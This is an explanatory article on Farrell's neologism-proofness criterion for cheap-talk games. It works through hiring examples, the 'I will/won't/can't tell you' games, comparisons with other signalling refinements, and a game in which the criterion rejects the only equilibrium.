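# Neologism-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games: Farrell's criterion and the types who would mimic

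## Cheap talk and the equilibria that standard refinements cannot remove, 1982–1987

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that does not directly affect either player's payoff, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked by an outsider. In a cheap-talk game, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both. Most such games have several equilibria, including one in which the receiver ignores the sender. Economists have therefore looked for refinements, which are rules that reject some equilibria as implausible. Joseph Farrell proposed the first refinement made for cheap talk in a working paper, *Credible neologisms in games of communication* (1985), and published it eight years later in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). His rule rejects an equilibrium if some sender could upset it with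 an unexpected statement that the receiver has good reason to believe. An equilibrium that survives this test is neologism-proof.

Game theorists of the 1980s had other refinements, some very powerful, but they had designed them for signals that directly reduce the sender's payoff. When applied to cheap talk, these refinements eliminate no equilibrium outcomes, not even those that look absurd.

### The sender–receiver game

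The sender has private information, called the sender's type, t, which belongs to a set T of possible types. The receiver knows only the prior probability p(t) of each type, which the sender also knows. The sender learns t and picks a message m from a set M, which might contain every reasonably short sentence of English. The receiver hears m and picks an action a. The sender's payoff is u(t, a) and the receiver's is v(t, a).

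Talk is "cheap" here only in the sense that neither player's payoff depends directly on the message m. In costly signalling, the message enters the payoffs directly. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, use the example of a used-car seller who offers a long warranty, which is expensive, especially for the owner of a bad car. Cheap talk can still change both players' payoffs, because the receiver may act on it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, were among the first to analyse a game of this form, with types spread along a line and a sender who wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

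The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies what each type of sender says, and how the receiver acts and what the receiver believes about the type after every possible message. No type can do better by sending a different message, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's action after each message must be the best one given the belief, and the belief must follow from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

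If no type sends a certain message, that message has probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine the receiver's belief after it. The definition then permits any belief, and most refinements work by restricting which beliefs are allowed.

### Sally and Rayco

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate the game with a hiring problem. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the Rayco Corporation puts the odds at 50–50. Rayco has two jobs to offer. The demanding job needs high ability, while the undemanding one would bore an able person, who would do it badly. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second. The two versions of the game differ only in what a low-ability Sally wants.

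| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability (both versions) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, first version | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, second version | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Rayco's decision depends only on q, the probability it assigns to high ability. Its expected payoff is q from the demanding job and 3(1 − q) from the undemanding job, so it prefers the demanding job only when q is above 3/4.

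The first version has an equilibrium in which Sally truthfully says whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco believes her and assigns the matching job. A high-ability Sally gets 2 and a low-ability Sally gets 1. Either would get 0 by lying, so neither wants to deviate, and Rayco is doing the best it can with accurate information. The equilibrium is fully revealing, meaning that the receiver learns the sender's type. Before Sally learns her ability, her expected payoff is 1.5 and Rayco's is 2.

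Now suppose Rayco ignores what Sally says. Its belief stays at the prior, q = 1/2, which is below 3/4, so it always gives her the undemanding job. Sally then has no reason to prefer one message to another, and if her message is unrelated to her ability, Rayco is right to ignore it. This is also an equilibrium, called the babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. A low-ability Sally still gets 1, but a high-ability Sally's payoff drops from 2 to 0, and Rayco's expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.5.

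There are no intermediate equilibrium outcomes. A high-ability Sally sends whichever message makes the demanding job most likely, and a low-ability Sally sends whichever makes it least likely. If those two likelihoods differ, the types never share a message and Rayco learns Sally's type. If they are equal, every message is equally likely to lead to the demanding job. Rayco's beliefs after the various messages must average out to the prior of 1/2, so at least one message in use leaves q at 1/2 or lower. Rayco answers that message with the undemanding job, and so must answer all the others the same way.

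In the second version, the demanding job is better paid and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so a low-ability Sally also wants it, since she gets 2 there and 1 in the other job. Full revelation is no longer an equilibrium, because a low-ability Sally would gain 1 by claiming high ability. Even if messages reveal ability only partly, both types want the message that makes the demanding job most likely, so all messages in use must make it equally likely. By the same averaging argument, that likelihood is zero. Sally's message might still shift Rayco's belief, for example to 0.6 after one message and 0.4 after another, but no such shift changes the job she gets.

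Farrell and Rabin explain the difference by what Sally wants Rayco to believe. In the first version, she wants Rayco to think she is able if and only if she is. In the second, she wants Rayco to think so whether or not it is true, so her claim gives Rayco no information. Their Sally is ruthless and tells the truth only when it benefits her. They concede that real people seem to lie less than this.

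### Which word, and which action

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium like the one in the job game. To see why, let a(T) be the receiver's best action given only the prior, and suppose the receiver chooses a(T) after every message. No type of sender can then gain by choosing one message over another, so all types can send the same message or randomize over the same messages with the same probabilities. Since every type is equally likely to send any given message, Bayes' rule returns the prior. The definition also allows the receiver to hold the prior after a message that nobody sends. The action a(T) is therefore a best reply to every message, and the equilibrium conditions hold. The argument assumes only that a best action against the prior exists or, as Kreps and Sobel put it, that the game without communication has an equilibrium.

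Cheap-talk games have many other equilibria, but most of the differences among them are harmless. In one equilibrium of the first job game, Sally says "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and Rayco understands the code. In another, she says "high" when her ability is low and "low" when it is high, and Rayco interprets her accordingly. Sally gets the right job in all of these equilibria. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, compare this to the colour of a house, which is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. An observer can predict which houses people will describe as white without knowing the word they will use. Two equilibria also give the same predictions if they differ only in how the receiver would respond to a message that nobody sends.

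The outcome, meaning the rule that links each type to the receiver's action, does matter. The revealing and babbling equilibria of the first job game have different outcomes, so a theory that allows both cannot predict whether an able Sally gets the demanding job.

Few people would hesitate over which equilibrium to expect in that game. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" because two English speakers with no reason to deceive each other will not treat "my ability is high" as noise. They don't object to babbling in the second version, where Rayco has good reason to disbelieve the claim. But they base this judgement on introspection, whereas a refinement is supposed to supply a rule that anyone can apply to other games.

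### Why refinements for costly signals reject nothing

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) gave the intuitive criterion, the best-known refinement for signalling games, its standard form. The criterion restricts the receiver's beliefs after a signal that no type sends in equilibrium. Let s be such a signal and u*(t) the equilibrium payoff of type t. First, set aside every type t that would get less than u*(t) by sending s, no matter which reply the receiver chose, as long as it was a best reply to some belief. Then suppose the receiver believes that s came from one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type t is then certain to get more than u*(t) by sending s.

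The second version of the job game adds a costly signal, which lets the criterion eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose Sally can take a training course that costs her 1.5, whatever her ability, and teaches her nothing Rayco cares about. In one equilibrium she never takes it and always gets the undemanding job, because Rayco would regard anyone with a certificate as low-ability. But a low-ability Sally already gets 1, and the course could bring her at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she would never take it. Rayco should therefore conclude that anyone who took it has high ability, and offer her the demanding job. A high-ability Sally then gets 0.5 instead of 0 by taking the course, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument works for any cost between 1 and 2. At a cost of 1 or less, it fails because a low-ability Sally would not lose by taking the course if it got her the demanding job.

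Kreps and Sobel explain why the argument fails for cheap talk, where messages do not directly affect payoffs. Take any type, the message it sends in equilibrium, and the receiver's reply. The receiver could interpret an unused message in the same way and reply with the same action. That reply is a best reply to a belief the receiver may hold, and it gives the type its equilibrium payoff. So no type is certain to lose by sending the unused message, and the criterion excludes no type. For the same reason, no type is certain to gain. Every equilibrium of every cheap-talk game therefore passes, including the babbling equilibrium in which Rayco disregards an honest and able Sally.

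Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, introduced divine equilibrium, a stronger refinement that further restricts what the receiver may believe after an unused signal. In a related test that Kreps and Sobel describe, the receiver also rules out a type whenever every reply that would tempt it to deviate would tempt some other type too. These rules can eliminate equilibria when signals are costly, but they fail with cheap talk for a more general reason that does not depend on the details of any one rule.

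The argument has two steps. The first is that all these rules restrict beliefs only after messages that no type sends; after a message in use, Bayes' rule already fixes the belief. The second is that any outcome of a cheap-talk game is also the outcome of an equilibrium in which no message goes unused. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, sketch the construction. Pick one message m* that some types send, and suppose k messages are unused. Whenever a type would have sent m*, let it choose at random, with equal probability, among m* and the k unused messages. If type t used to send m* with probability s(t), it now sends each of these k + 1 messages with probability s(t)/(k + 1). The receiver's belief in type t after hearing any one of them is

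p(t) · s(t)/(k + 1), divided by the sum of the same expression over all types.

The factor 1/(k + 1) cancels, so the receiver's belief after each of the k + 1 messages is the same as it was after m*, and the receiver responds as before to m*. Each message leads to an action that was already available, so no type gains a new option, and the types that randomise are indifferent. The outcome is unchanged, but no unused message remains whose interpretation a refinement could restrict.

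In the first job game, suppose Sally could also say "no comment". In the revealing equilibrium, a high-ability Sally can toss a coin to choose between "my ability is high" and "no comment", and Rayco gives her the demanding job after either. In the babbling equilibrium, both types can choose among all three phrases with equal probability, and Rayco's belief stays at 1/2. A refinement might still rule out a particular equilibrium that leaves "no comment" unused, but it cannot rule out the outcome, because an equilibrium with the same outcome uses all three phrases and survives.

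Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, draw the same conclusion about the rules of Banks and Sobel and of Cho and Kreps, and about the wider family based on strategic stability, a demanding test of whether equilibria survive small perturbations of play. Gordon and colleagues give an example with two equally likely types, two messages and two actions, in which both players get 2 if the action matches the type and 0 otherwise. The players have no conflict of interest, yet in one equilibrium both randomise, the message conveys no information and each player expects 1. This equilibrium satisfies the standard refinements from perfection to strategic stability.

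Kreps and Sobel trace the difficulty to the model, in which "signals have no natural meaning at all", so no interpretation of them can be ruled out. Even the statement "my ability is high" has no built-in meaning in the formal game. Farrell addressed this by assuming that some messages always remain unused and that they keep their ordinary meaning in a language the players already share. The receiver therefore understands such a message, which Farrell called a neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it.

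## Farrell's criterion: statements that are understood and then judged, 1985–1993

*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* assumes that communication can fail because the listener doesn't believe a statement, but not because she doesn't understand it. Farrell and Rabin call this the "rich-language assumption." On their account, a listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe them.

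### Why some messages stay unused

Lai and Lim separate two parts of the assumption. The language is common, meaning that both players know the literal meaning of every message, and rich, meaning that for every non-empty set K of types, some message literally means "my type is in K". With two types there are three such meanings, namely "my type is t1", "my type is t2" and "my type is one or the other", which amounts to "I won't tell you". Farrell also assumes that any equilibrium one wants to test leaves a message with each of these meanings unused. He calls these unused messages neologisms, from the Greek for "new word", although the words may be ordinary and only their use in this game is new.

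The criterion could not be applied if the sender chose at random among all the phrases that lead to the same reply, because no phrase would be left unused. Farrell considers such an equilibrium implausible. For instance, a sender with even a slight preference for short and simple messages will settle on one phrase and drop its longer equivalents.

This is a sensible remark about how people talk, but not a derivation. If a sender cares about the length of her message, her payoffs depend on the message, so strictly speaking her talk is no longer cheap. Lai and Lim list the lack of a complete formal account of unused messages as one of the criterion's limitations. They add that literal meaning matters only for messages outside the tested equilibrium, while the language inside it remains arbitrary. Farrell's criterion therefore selects among outcomes but does not determine which words people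 use to reach them.

### The definition and the test

Suppose the receiver believes the statement "my type is in K" and nothing more. She then assigns each type t in K the probability p(t)/p(K), where p(K) is the total prior probability of K, and she assigns zero to every other type. Let a(K) be her best action given this belief. When K contains a single type t, a(K) is simply a(t), and when K is the whole set T, it is the babbling action a(T). Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, state the definition for the case where this best action is always unique. As before, let u*(t) be the payoff of type t in the tested equilibrium. The neologism "my type is in K" is credible if

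- u(t, a(K)) > u*(t) for every type t in K, and
- u(t, a(K)) ≤ u*(t) for every type t outside K.

The equilibrium is neologism-proof if no set K meets both conditions.

The receiver's belief about the speaker determines her action, and her action determines which types would want to speak. The neologism is credible when the types who would want to send it are exactly the types it names. If G(K) is the set of types that strictly gain from a(K), the two conditions are together equivalent to G(K) = K. A type in G(K) but not in K is a mimic, who would send the neologism although it is false. The neologism is also not credible if some type in K does not gain, because the receiver would then be wrong to expect that type among the speakers.

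The conditions treat ties differently inside and outside K. Because every type in K strictly gains, each sends the neologism for certain, and Bayes' rule gives the belief p(t)/p(K). If a type in K were indifferent, it might send the neologism only some of the time, and the receiver's belief would have to account for that. An indifferent type outside K has no reason to switch, and Farrell assumes that it keeps sending its equilibrium message.

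To apply the criterion, one writes down u*(t) for every type. Then, for each non-empty set K of types, one finds a(K) and lists the types that would strictly gain from it. The equilibrium fails if this list is K itself for any K, and passes otherwise. There are 3 sets to check in a game with two types, 7 in a game with three and 1,023 in a game with ten.

Each version of the job game has only three statements to check. In the babbling equilibrium of either version, Sally gets the undemanding job, which is worth 0 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She would get the same job if Rayco believed "my ability is low" or "I won't tell you", so neither type gains from those statements. "My ability is high" would get her the demanding job. In the first version, a high-ability Sally would gain 2 from this and a low-ability Sally would lose 1, so the statement is credible and the babbling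 equilibrium fails. In the second version, a low-ability Sally would also gain, by 1, which makes her a mimic. The statement is therefore not credible, and the babbling equilibrium survives. These results match the conclusions Farrell and Rabin reached by introspection.

### "I will tell you" and "I won't tell you"

Farrell illustrated the criterion with small games whose names describe what the sender would like to say. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, gives the sender's payoffs for three of them. Two appear below. In the third, "I can't tell you", the criterion rejects the game's only equilibrium.

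| Receiver's action | "I will tell you": t1 | "I will tell you": t2 | "I won't tell you": t1 | "I won't tell you": t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(t1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a(t2) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| a(T) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) give payoffs for the receiver in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*. The two types are equally likely. In both games the receiver gets 3 for the action that matches the type, 0 for the action that matches the other type, and 2 for the safe action a(T). She therefore chooses a(t1) only if she thinks the probability of t1 is at least 2/3, a(t2) only if she thinks it is at most 1/3, and a(T) in between.

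In the babbling equilibrium of "I will tell you", the receiver chooses a(T) and each type gets 2. If she believed the neologism "my type is t1", she would choose a(t1), giving t1 a payoff of 3 and t2 a payoff of 0. Only t1 wants to say it, so it is credible and babbling is not neologism-proof. The neologism "my type is t2" would also rule it out. The fully revealing equilibrium is neologism-proof because each type already gets 3, its highest possible payoff.

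In "I won't tell you", the sender does better when the receiver stays uninformed. The fully revealing equilibrium exists because a type that passes for the other gets 0 instead of 1. But suppose the sender uses a message that means "my type is t1 or t2". A receiver who believes this learns nothing and chooses a(T), and each type then gets 2 instead of 1. The types that gain are exactly those in the message, {t1, t2}, so the fully revealing equilibrium is not neologism-proof. The babbling equilibrium is neologism-proof because it already gives both types their maximum of 2.

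The game also has equilibria between these two. In one of them, t2 always sends a message m′, while t1 tosses a coin between m′ and another message m. After m, the receiver knows she faces t1 and chooses a(t1). After m′, she puts the probability of t1 at 1/3, which leaves her indifferent between a(t2) and a(T), and she tosses a coin between them. Type t1 gets 1 from either message, while t2 gets 1.5 from m′ and would get 0 from m. "I won't tell you" would give both types 2 if the receiver believed it, so this equilibrium fails too.

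Whether Farrell's criterion rejects the revealing equilibrium depends on which messages are available. Blume, Lai and Lim imagine a version of the game with only two messages, "my type is t1" and "I won't tell". In one equilibrium, t1 sends the first and t2 sends the second, so the receiver learns the type from either message. Both messages are already in use, which leaves no neologism to test, and the equilibrium passes by default. They suspect that people would still pool on "I won't tell". If they are right, the criterion is missing something here, since the reason to expect silence has not changed.

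Farrell also gives an informal evolutionary interpretation of his idea, in which players start without a common language. An equilibrium is a settled habit in a population, and a neologism is a new signal whose meaning develops through use. Farrell uses his own example, but Lai and Lim apply the reasoning to a game with the incentives of "I won't tell you". Suppose the population has settled on revelation when a new symbol appears. Receivers have no precedent for it, so they learn nothing from it and choose a(T). Both types prefer this response to the one they had, so both begin to use the symbol. It comes to mean "either type", which justifies the receivers' response.

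The outcome depends largely on how receivers first respond to the symbol. If they took it for a variant of t1's usual message, they would answer with a(t1). Type t1 would get the same payoff as before, t2 would get less, and the types could continue to reveal themselves. A common language removes this uncertainty because its words have literal meanings.

### The right to silence

Both job games fit a simpler rule, that talk should convey as much information as it can without giving anyone an incentive to lie. Farrell and Rabin reject this rule using a game with the same incentives as "I won't tell you". Sally knows which of two tasks is efficient. Rayco can hire her for Job 1 or Job 2, or make her a highly paid manager who chooses the task herself. As before, Sally's payoff comes first.

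| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

With even odds, Rayco expects 1.5 from either specific job and 3 from hiring a manager. Under babbling, it therefore makes Sally the manager, and both get 3. There is also a fully revealing equilibrium, in which Sally names the efficient task and Rayco gives her that job. She gets 2 and would get only 1 by lying. The simpler rule selects this equilibrium because it conveys all the information and nobody wants to lie.

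Farrell and Rabin ask why Sally does not keep quiet. She cannot in the revealing equilibrium, because Rayco takes anything she says as evidence that one job or the other is efficient. Even if she said that she refused to answer, or hummed a tune, Rayco would have to conclude "ah, she's revealing that Job 1 is efficient", or the same about Job 2. This is consistent with the equilibrium conditions, but it requires a language that has words for both jobs and no way to say "no comment". If Rayco understands the refusal, it has good reason to take it at face value, since Sally wants to be manager whichever job is efficient. Her payoff then rises from 2 to 3, so the revealing equilibrium fails the test.

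The babbling equilibrium in the first job game survives only if Rayco misunderstands "I have high ability", and the revealing equilibrium here survives only if it misunderstands "I won't tell you". Farrell's criterion removes both because it requires the receiver to understand the sender. The receiver ends up with more information in the first case and less in the second.

Rayco would rather have the information, since it gets 5 if Sally reveals it and only 3 if she stays silent. It might therefore announce that it will put Sally in Job 1 unless she asks for Job 2, and silence would then naturally be taken as a choice of Job 1. Farrell and Rabin agree that Rayco would like to commit to this. But in a game played once, with no means of commitment, they argue that Rayco will not carry out the threat, because once Sally has refused to answer, its best reply is to make her manager. The argument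 for silence therefore applies to informal talk, but not to an employer who can set binding rules for the conversation in advance.

With three types, the criterion can also select partial disclosure. Baliga and Sjöström give an example with three equally likely types and four actions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type t1 | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Type t2 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
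| Type t3 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

The receiver's best action is A if she is sure of t1, B if she is sure of t2, and D if she knows only that the type is t1 or t2. It is C for each of the four sets of types that include t3. Under babbling she chooses C and every type gets 1. The statement "my type is t1" would raise t1's payoff to 4, but it would also raise t3's to 3, so t3 would mimic t1 and the statement is not credible. "My type is t2" is not credible for the same reason. The statement "my type is t1 or t2" leads to D, which gives t1 and t2 a payoff of 2 each and t3 only −1, so it is credible and babbling is not neologism-proof.

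No equilibrium is fully revealing, because t3 would claim to be t1. In one equilibrium, however, t1 and t2 send the same message, which the receiver answers with D, while t3 sends another and gets C. The equilibrium payoffs are now 2, 2 and 1. This equilibrium is neologism-proof, because t3 would still gain from making the more precise claims of t1 and t2, and no type would gain from any other statement. In this game a sender can credibly make a vague claim when she cannot credibly make a precise one, because t3 gains only by imitating the precise claim.

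Baliga and Sjöström built the example to question the test's assumption that the receiver hears one message and then acts. A receiver who has just learned that the type is t1 or t2 would like to ask which. With t3 ruled out, both types would answer truthfully, since the truth now gets them 4 instead of 2. But if t3 foresees the question, it will claim to be "t1 or t2" and then "t1", for a payoff of 3. The partial disclosure then fails and babbling survives their amended criterion, which leaves the receiver worse off than if it could promise not to ask.

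### Grossman and Perry's test without language

In 1986, between Farrell's working paper and its publication, Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry published perfect sequential equilibrium, a closely related refinement for signalling games in general. When the receiver sees an unexpected signal, she looks for a set K of types that could have sent it. She supposes that the signal came from K, works out her best reply, and checks whether the types in K, and only those types, would gain from that reply. If such a set exists, she must believe that the signal came from it, and an equilibrium fails if it cannot be sustained under that belief. Lai and Lim note that the concept lacks Farrell's natural-language element but is otherwise close to his. Baliga and Sjöström treat the two as sharing a single logic.

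Zeng compares what several refinements select in well-known signalling games, including Cho and Kreps's beer–quiche game. The sender is "surly" with probability 0.9 and a "wimp" with probability 0.1, and the receiver sees what he has for breakfast before deciding whether to challenge him to a duel. A surly sender prefers beer and a wimp prefers quiche, but both care more about avoiding the duel, and the receiver wants to fight only a wimp. In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche because the receiver would challenge anyone who drank beer. If she instead believed that only the surly type would drink beer, she would not fight a beer drinker. The surly type would then gain by switching to beer, but the wimp would not, because he already has his favourite breakfast and no duel. Grossman and Perry's test therefore rejects this equilibrium, as the intuitive criterion does, and keeps the one in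 which both types drink beer.

The two refinements disagree about the hiding game, another example that Zeng takes from Cho and Kreps. It has two equally likely types and two signals. The signal m1 ends the game, while m2 lets the receiver choose among three actions. In one equilibrium, both types send m2 and the receiver, who learns nothing, chooses the middle action. In another, both types send m1, because the receiver would answer m2 with an action that hurts them. All players do better in the equilibrium with m2. The intuitive criterion keeps both equilibria, because it cannot exclude either type as the source of m2, and under the least favourable belief neither type would gain from sending it. Grossman and Perry's test rejects the equilibrium with m1, because if the receiver attributes m2 to both types, she keeps her prior and chooses the middle action, and both types gain. The reasoning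 is the same as for "I won't tell you", but with a signal instead of a sentence.

A game that Grossman and Perry credit to David Kreps shows what a sentence can add. Two equally likely types can each send m1 or m2, and in one equilibrium both send m1 and get 0.1. If the receiver attributed m2 to t1 alone, t1 could get 1 by sending it and t2 would have no reason to follow. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both interpretations pass the consistency check, and nothing about m2 indicates which one is right. Perfect sequential equilibrium still rejects the equilibrium in which both types send m1, because some type would deviate under either interpretation.

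Zeng thinks this equilibrium is the reasonable prediction. A receiver who cannot tell which interpretation applies will randomise after m2, and neither type will then risk sending it. If the sender could also speak, the problem would disappear, because each type could send m2 with a statement of its type and get 1. In Farrell's setting the neologism names K, so the receiver can check that set without having to guess which one the sender means.

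Grossman and Perry's check also restricts beliefs only after unused signals, so without Farrell's assumption that some messages stay unused, it would not reject any cheap-talk outcome.

### Uses in applied models

*Cheap talk, neologisms, and bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1988) applied the criterion to negotiations between parties with private information. Lai and Lim list it among the papers that rely on neologism-proofness for sharper predictions, along with Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) and Austen-Smith (1990).

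Later authors applied the idea to disclosure models, in which a sender may be vague but cannot lie, and they often call it the Grossman–Perry–Farrell criterion. In these models only types in K can send the message "my type is in K", so no other type can mimic them. The condition on types outside K is therefore unnecessary, and the only remaining test is whether every type in K would strictly gain.

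Two recent papers use this version of the test to defend equilibria reached by other means. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's estimate of an unknown state, and in equilibrium the sender reveals only which group of states contains the true one. The test rejects none of these equilibria. For every state in some set K to gain, the average state in K would have to be high enough to earn a better response than any state in K now receives. But the paper's equilibrium conditions imply that K would then contain a state that already receives such a response, a contradiction.

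*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) applies the test to an auditor who reports to a manager. The equilibrium depends on what the manager is assumed to believe after an unexpected report. The author calls this belief "wishful", and a sceptical reader might think it arbitrary. The author finds no interval of types that would all gain by announcing that they belong to it, and concludes that the assumed belief survives the test.

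## A game whose only equilibrium is rejected: what the criterion leaves out

In a cheap-talk game, unlike in a disclosure model, any type can say "my type is in K", so the criterion has to rule out claims that types outside K would want to make too. Farrell's second condition checks this by comparing what such a type would get from the neologism with what it gets in the equilibrium being tested. This comparison can go wrong, as in his game "I can't tell you". Babbling is that game's only equilibrium outcome, but the criterion rejects it because of a statement that would lose its meaning once the receiver came to expect it.

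### One outcome, mixed strategies included

Zeng gives the sender's payoffs. The receiver's payoffs and the even prior are the same as in "I will tell you" and "I won't tell you".

| Receiver's action | Payoff of t1 | Payoff of t2 | Receiver's payoff if the type is t1 | Receiver's payoff if the type is t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(t1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| a(t2) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a(T) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

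Type t1 wants the receiver to recognise it. Type t2 most wants her to stay uninformed, but it would rather be mistaken for t1 than be recognised as t2.

Full revelation is not an equilibrium, because t2 would get 0 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming to be t1. To rule out partial revelation, let q be the probability that the receiver assigns to t1 after some message. As in the other two games, her best reply changes from a(t2) to a(T) at q = 1/3 and from a(T) to a(t1) at q = 2/3. She may randomise between the two neighbouring actions at each of these points, but she never mixes a(t1) with a(t2). Type t1's payoff rises with each change in her reply, from −1 to 0 to 2.

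In any equilibrium, t1 sends only messages that draw its favourite reply among those available. Because t1 is never indifferent between two different replies, all its messages draw the same reply, r.

The reply r cannot be a(t2). That is the worst reply for t1, so the receiver would have to answer every message with it, and q would be at most 1/3 after every message in use. But the receiver's beliefs must average out to the prior of 1/2. Therefore r includes a(T) or a(t1) with some probability, and it gives t2 more than 0. If t2 sent a message that t1 never sends, it would reveal itself and get exactly 0, so it sends only messages that the receiver answers with r, as t1 does.

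Every message in use now gets the same reply, r. If r put any weight on a(t1), q would be at least 2/3 after every message, and if it put any weight on a(t2), q would be at most 1/3 after every message. The averaging argument rules out both cases, so r must be a(T), as under babbling.

### The statement that upsets it

Under babbling, t1 gets 0 and t2 gets 2. Suppose the receiver believed the neologism "my type is t1" and chose a(t1). Type t1 would then get 2 instead of 0, and t2 would get 1 instead of 2. Only t1, the type the statement names, would gain, so the statement is credible and babbling is not neologism-proof. The other two statements don't rule out babbling, because "my type is t2" would lower both types' payoffs and "I won't tell you" would leave them unchanged.

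This game has no other equilibrium outcome, so none of its equilibria is neologism-proof. Farrell acknowledges in the abstract of *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium.

The table below traces the deviation further than the criterion does. In it, "silence" stands for whatever both types say under babbling, and the claim is "my type is t1".

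| Situation | Reply to the claim | Reply to silence | t1 gets | t2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types stay silent | – | a(T) | 0 | 2 |
| t1 makes the claim, and the receiver treats silence as before | a(t1) | a(T) | 2 | 2 |
| The receiver realises that only t2 is still silent | a(t1) | a(t2) | 2 | 0 |
| t2 makes the claim as well | a(t1) | a(t2) | 2 | 1 |
| The receiver realises that both types make the claim | a(T) | a(t2) | 0 | 2 |

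Farrell's test stops at the second row, where t2 has no reason to lie. In the third row t2 does have a reason, because staying silent now reveals its type. Once both types claim to be t1, the claim conveys nothing, so the receiver goes back to a(T) and the players are babbling again, with "my type is t1" as the meaningless message.

The process cannot settle at a point where only some senders of type t2 lie. If t1 always makes the claim and t2 makes it with probability x, the receiver's belief in t1 after hearing it is 1/(1 + x). When x is below 1/2, this belief exceeds 2/3, and t2 gets 1 from lying and 0 from silence. When x is above 1/2, the receiver switches to a(T), which raises t2's payoff from lying to 2.

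Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, describe t2's reasoning in essentially the same game, taken from Matthew Rabin's *Communication between Rational Agents* (1990). Each of t2's payoffs is lower by 2 in their version, which does not affect its choices. If t1 is very likely to make the claim, t2 reveals its type by saying anything else. It does better to make the same claim, which destroys the claim's credibility, and t1 cannot prevent this.

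### Which payoff the comparison uses

Farrell asks whether types outside the claimed set would lie, but he compares t2's payoff from lying with its equilibrium payoff, u*(t2) = 2. Type t2 gets 2 from silence only because t1 is silent too. Once t1 sends the neologism instead, t2 gets 0 from silence. The criterion does not account for this drop.

The omission is easy to state for any set K when the tested equilibrium is babbling. For a type t outside K, Farrell requires

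u(t, a(K)) ≤ u(t, a(T)).

But if the receiver expects the types in K to speak up, she takes silence to mean that the type is not in K. She then chooses her best action for the remaining types, which can be written a(T∖K). What matters to t at that point is whether

u(t, a(K)) ≤ u(t, a(T∖K)).

In "I can't tell you", the first inequality, 1 ≤ 2, holds, and the second, 1 ≤ 0, fails. If the tested equilibrium is not babbling, the same correction applies to each message that loses some of its senders.

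The two inequalities often agree. In the job games, Rayco assigns the undemanding job both when it knows nothing and when it is sure that Sally has low ability. A silent, low-ability Sally therefore gets 1 either way, so the choice of payoff doesn't affect the test. In "I will tell you", t2 gets 0 from posing as t1, which is less than both the 2 it gets from babbling and the 3 it gets when the receiver recognises it. The revealing equilibrium in "I won't tell you" also fails under either inequality, because the neologism there covers both types and leaves no type outside it to check.

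The same omission can also protect an implausible equilibrium. Suppose each type gets 2 if the receiver identifies it correctly, 1 if she takes it for the other type and 0 if she chooses a(T), while her own payoffs stay as they were. Everyone does better under full revelation than under babbling. Yet "my type is t1" is not credible against babbling, because t2 would also gain by saying it, getting 1 instead of 0. "My type is t2" fails for the same reason, so babbling is neologism-proof. But if the receiver expected t1 to identify itself, t2 could get 2 by saying something else, so it would not want to lie. Farrell's comparison therefore counts t2 as a mimic even though t2 would stop mimicking once the claim was established, whereas in "I can't tell you" it leaves out a type that would start mimicking at that point.

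### The condition for two types

With two types, the payoffs that cause the failure are easy to identify. The statement "my type is t1" is credible against babbling if

- u(t1, a(t1)) > u(t1, a(T)), and
- u(t2, a(t1)) ≤ u(t2, a(T)).

For full revelation to be an equilibrium, t2 must not want to pose as t1, which means that u(t2, a(t1)) ≤ u(t2, a(t2)). The criterion therefore rejects babbling in favour of a claim that t2 would undermine when t1 prefers a(t1) to a(T) and

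u(t2, a(T)) ≥ u(t2, a(t1)) > u(t2, a(t2)).

Type t2 must like being taken for t1 no more than remaining unidentified, but more than being identified as t2. It then has no reason to imitate t1 under babbling, but it does once t1 has identified itself, because silence would then reveal t2.

If t1 also likes a(t1) best of the three actions, and the receiver responds to her beliefs as she does in Farrell's game, no equilibrium is neologism-proof. The claim to be t1 is credible against every equilibrium because t1 always strictly gains from it and t2 never does. If t2 got less in some equilibrium than it would from a(t1), every message in use would have to lead to a(t2) with some probability. Then q would be at most 1/3 after every message, which contradicts the prior. If t1 already got its best payoff, all its messages would have to lead to a(t1). Type t2 would copy them to avoid exposing itself,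 so q would be at least 2/3 after every message, which also contradicts the prior.

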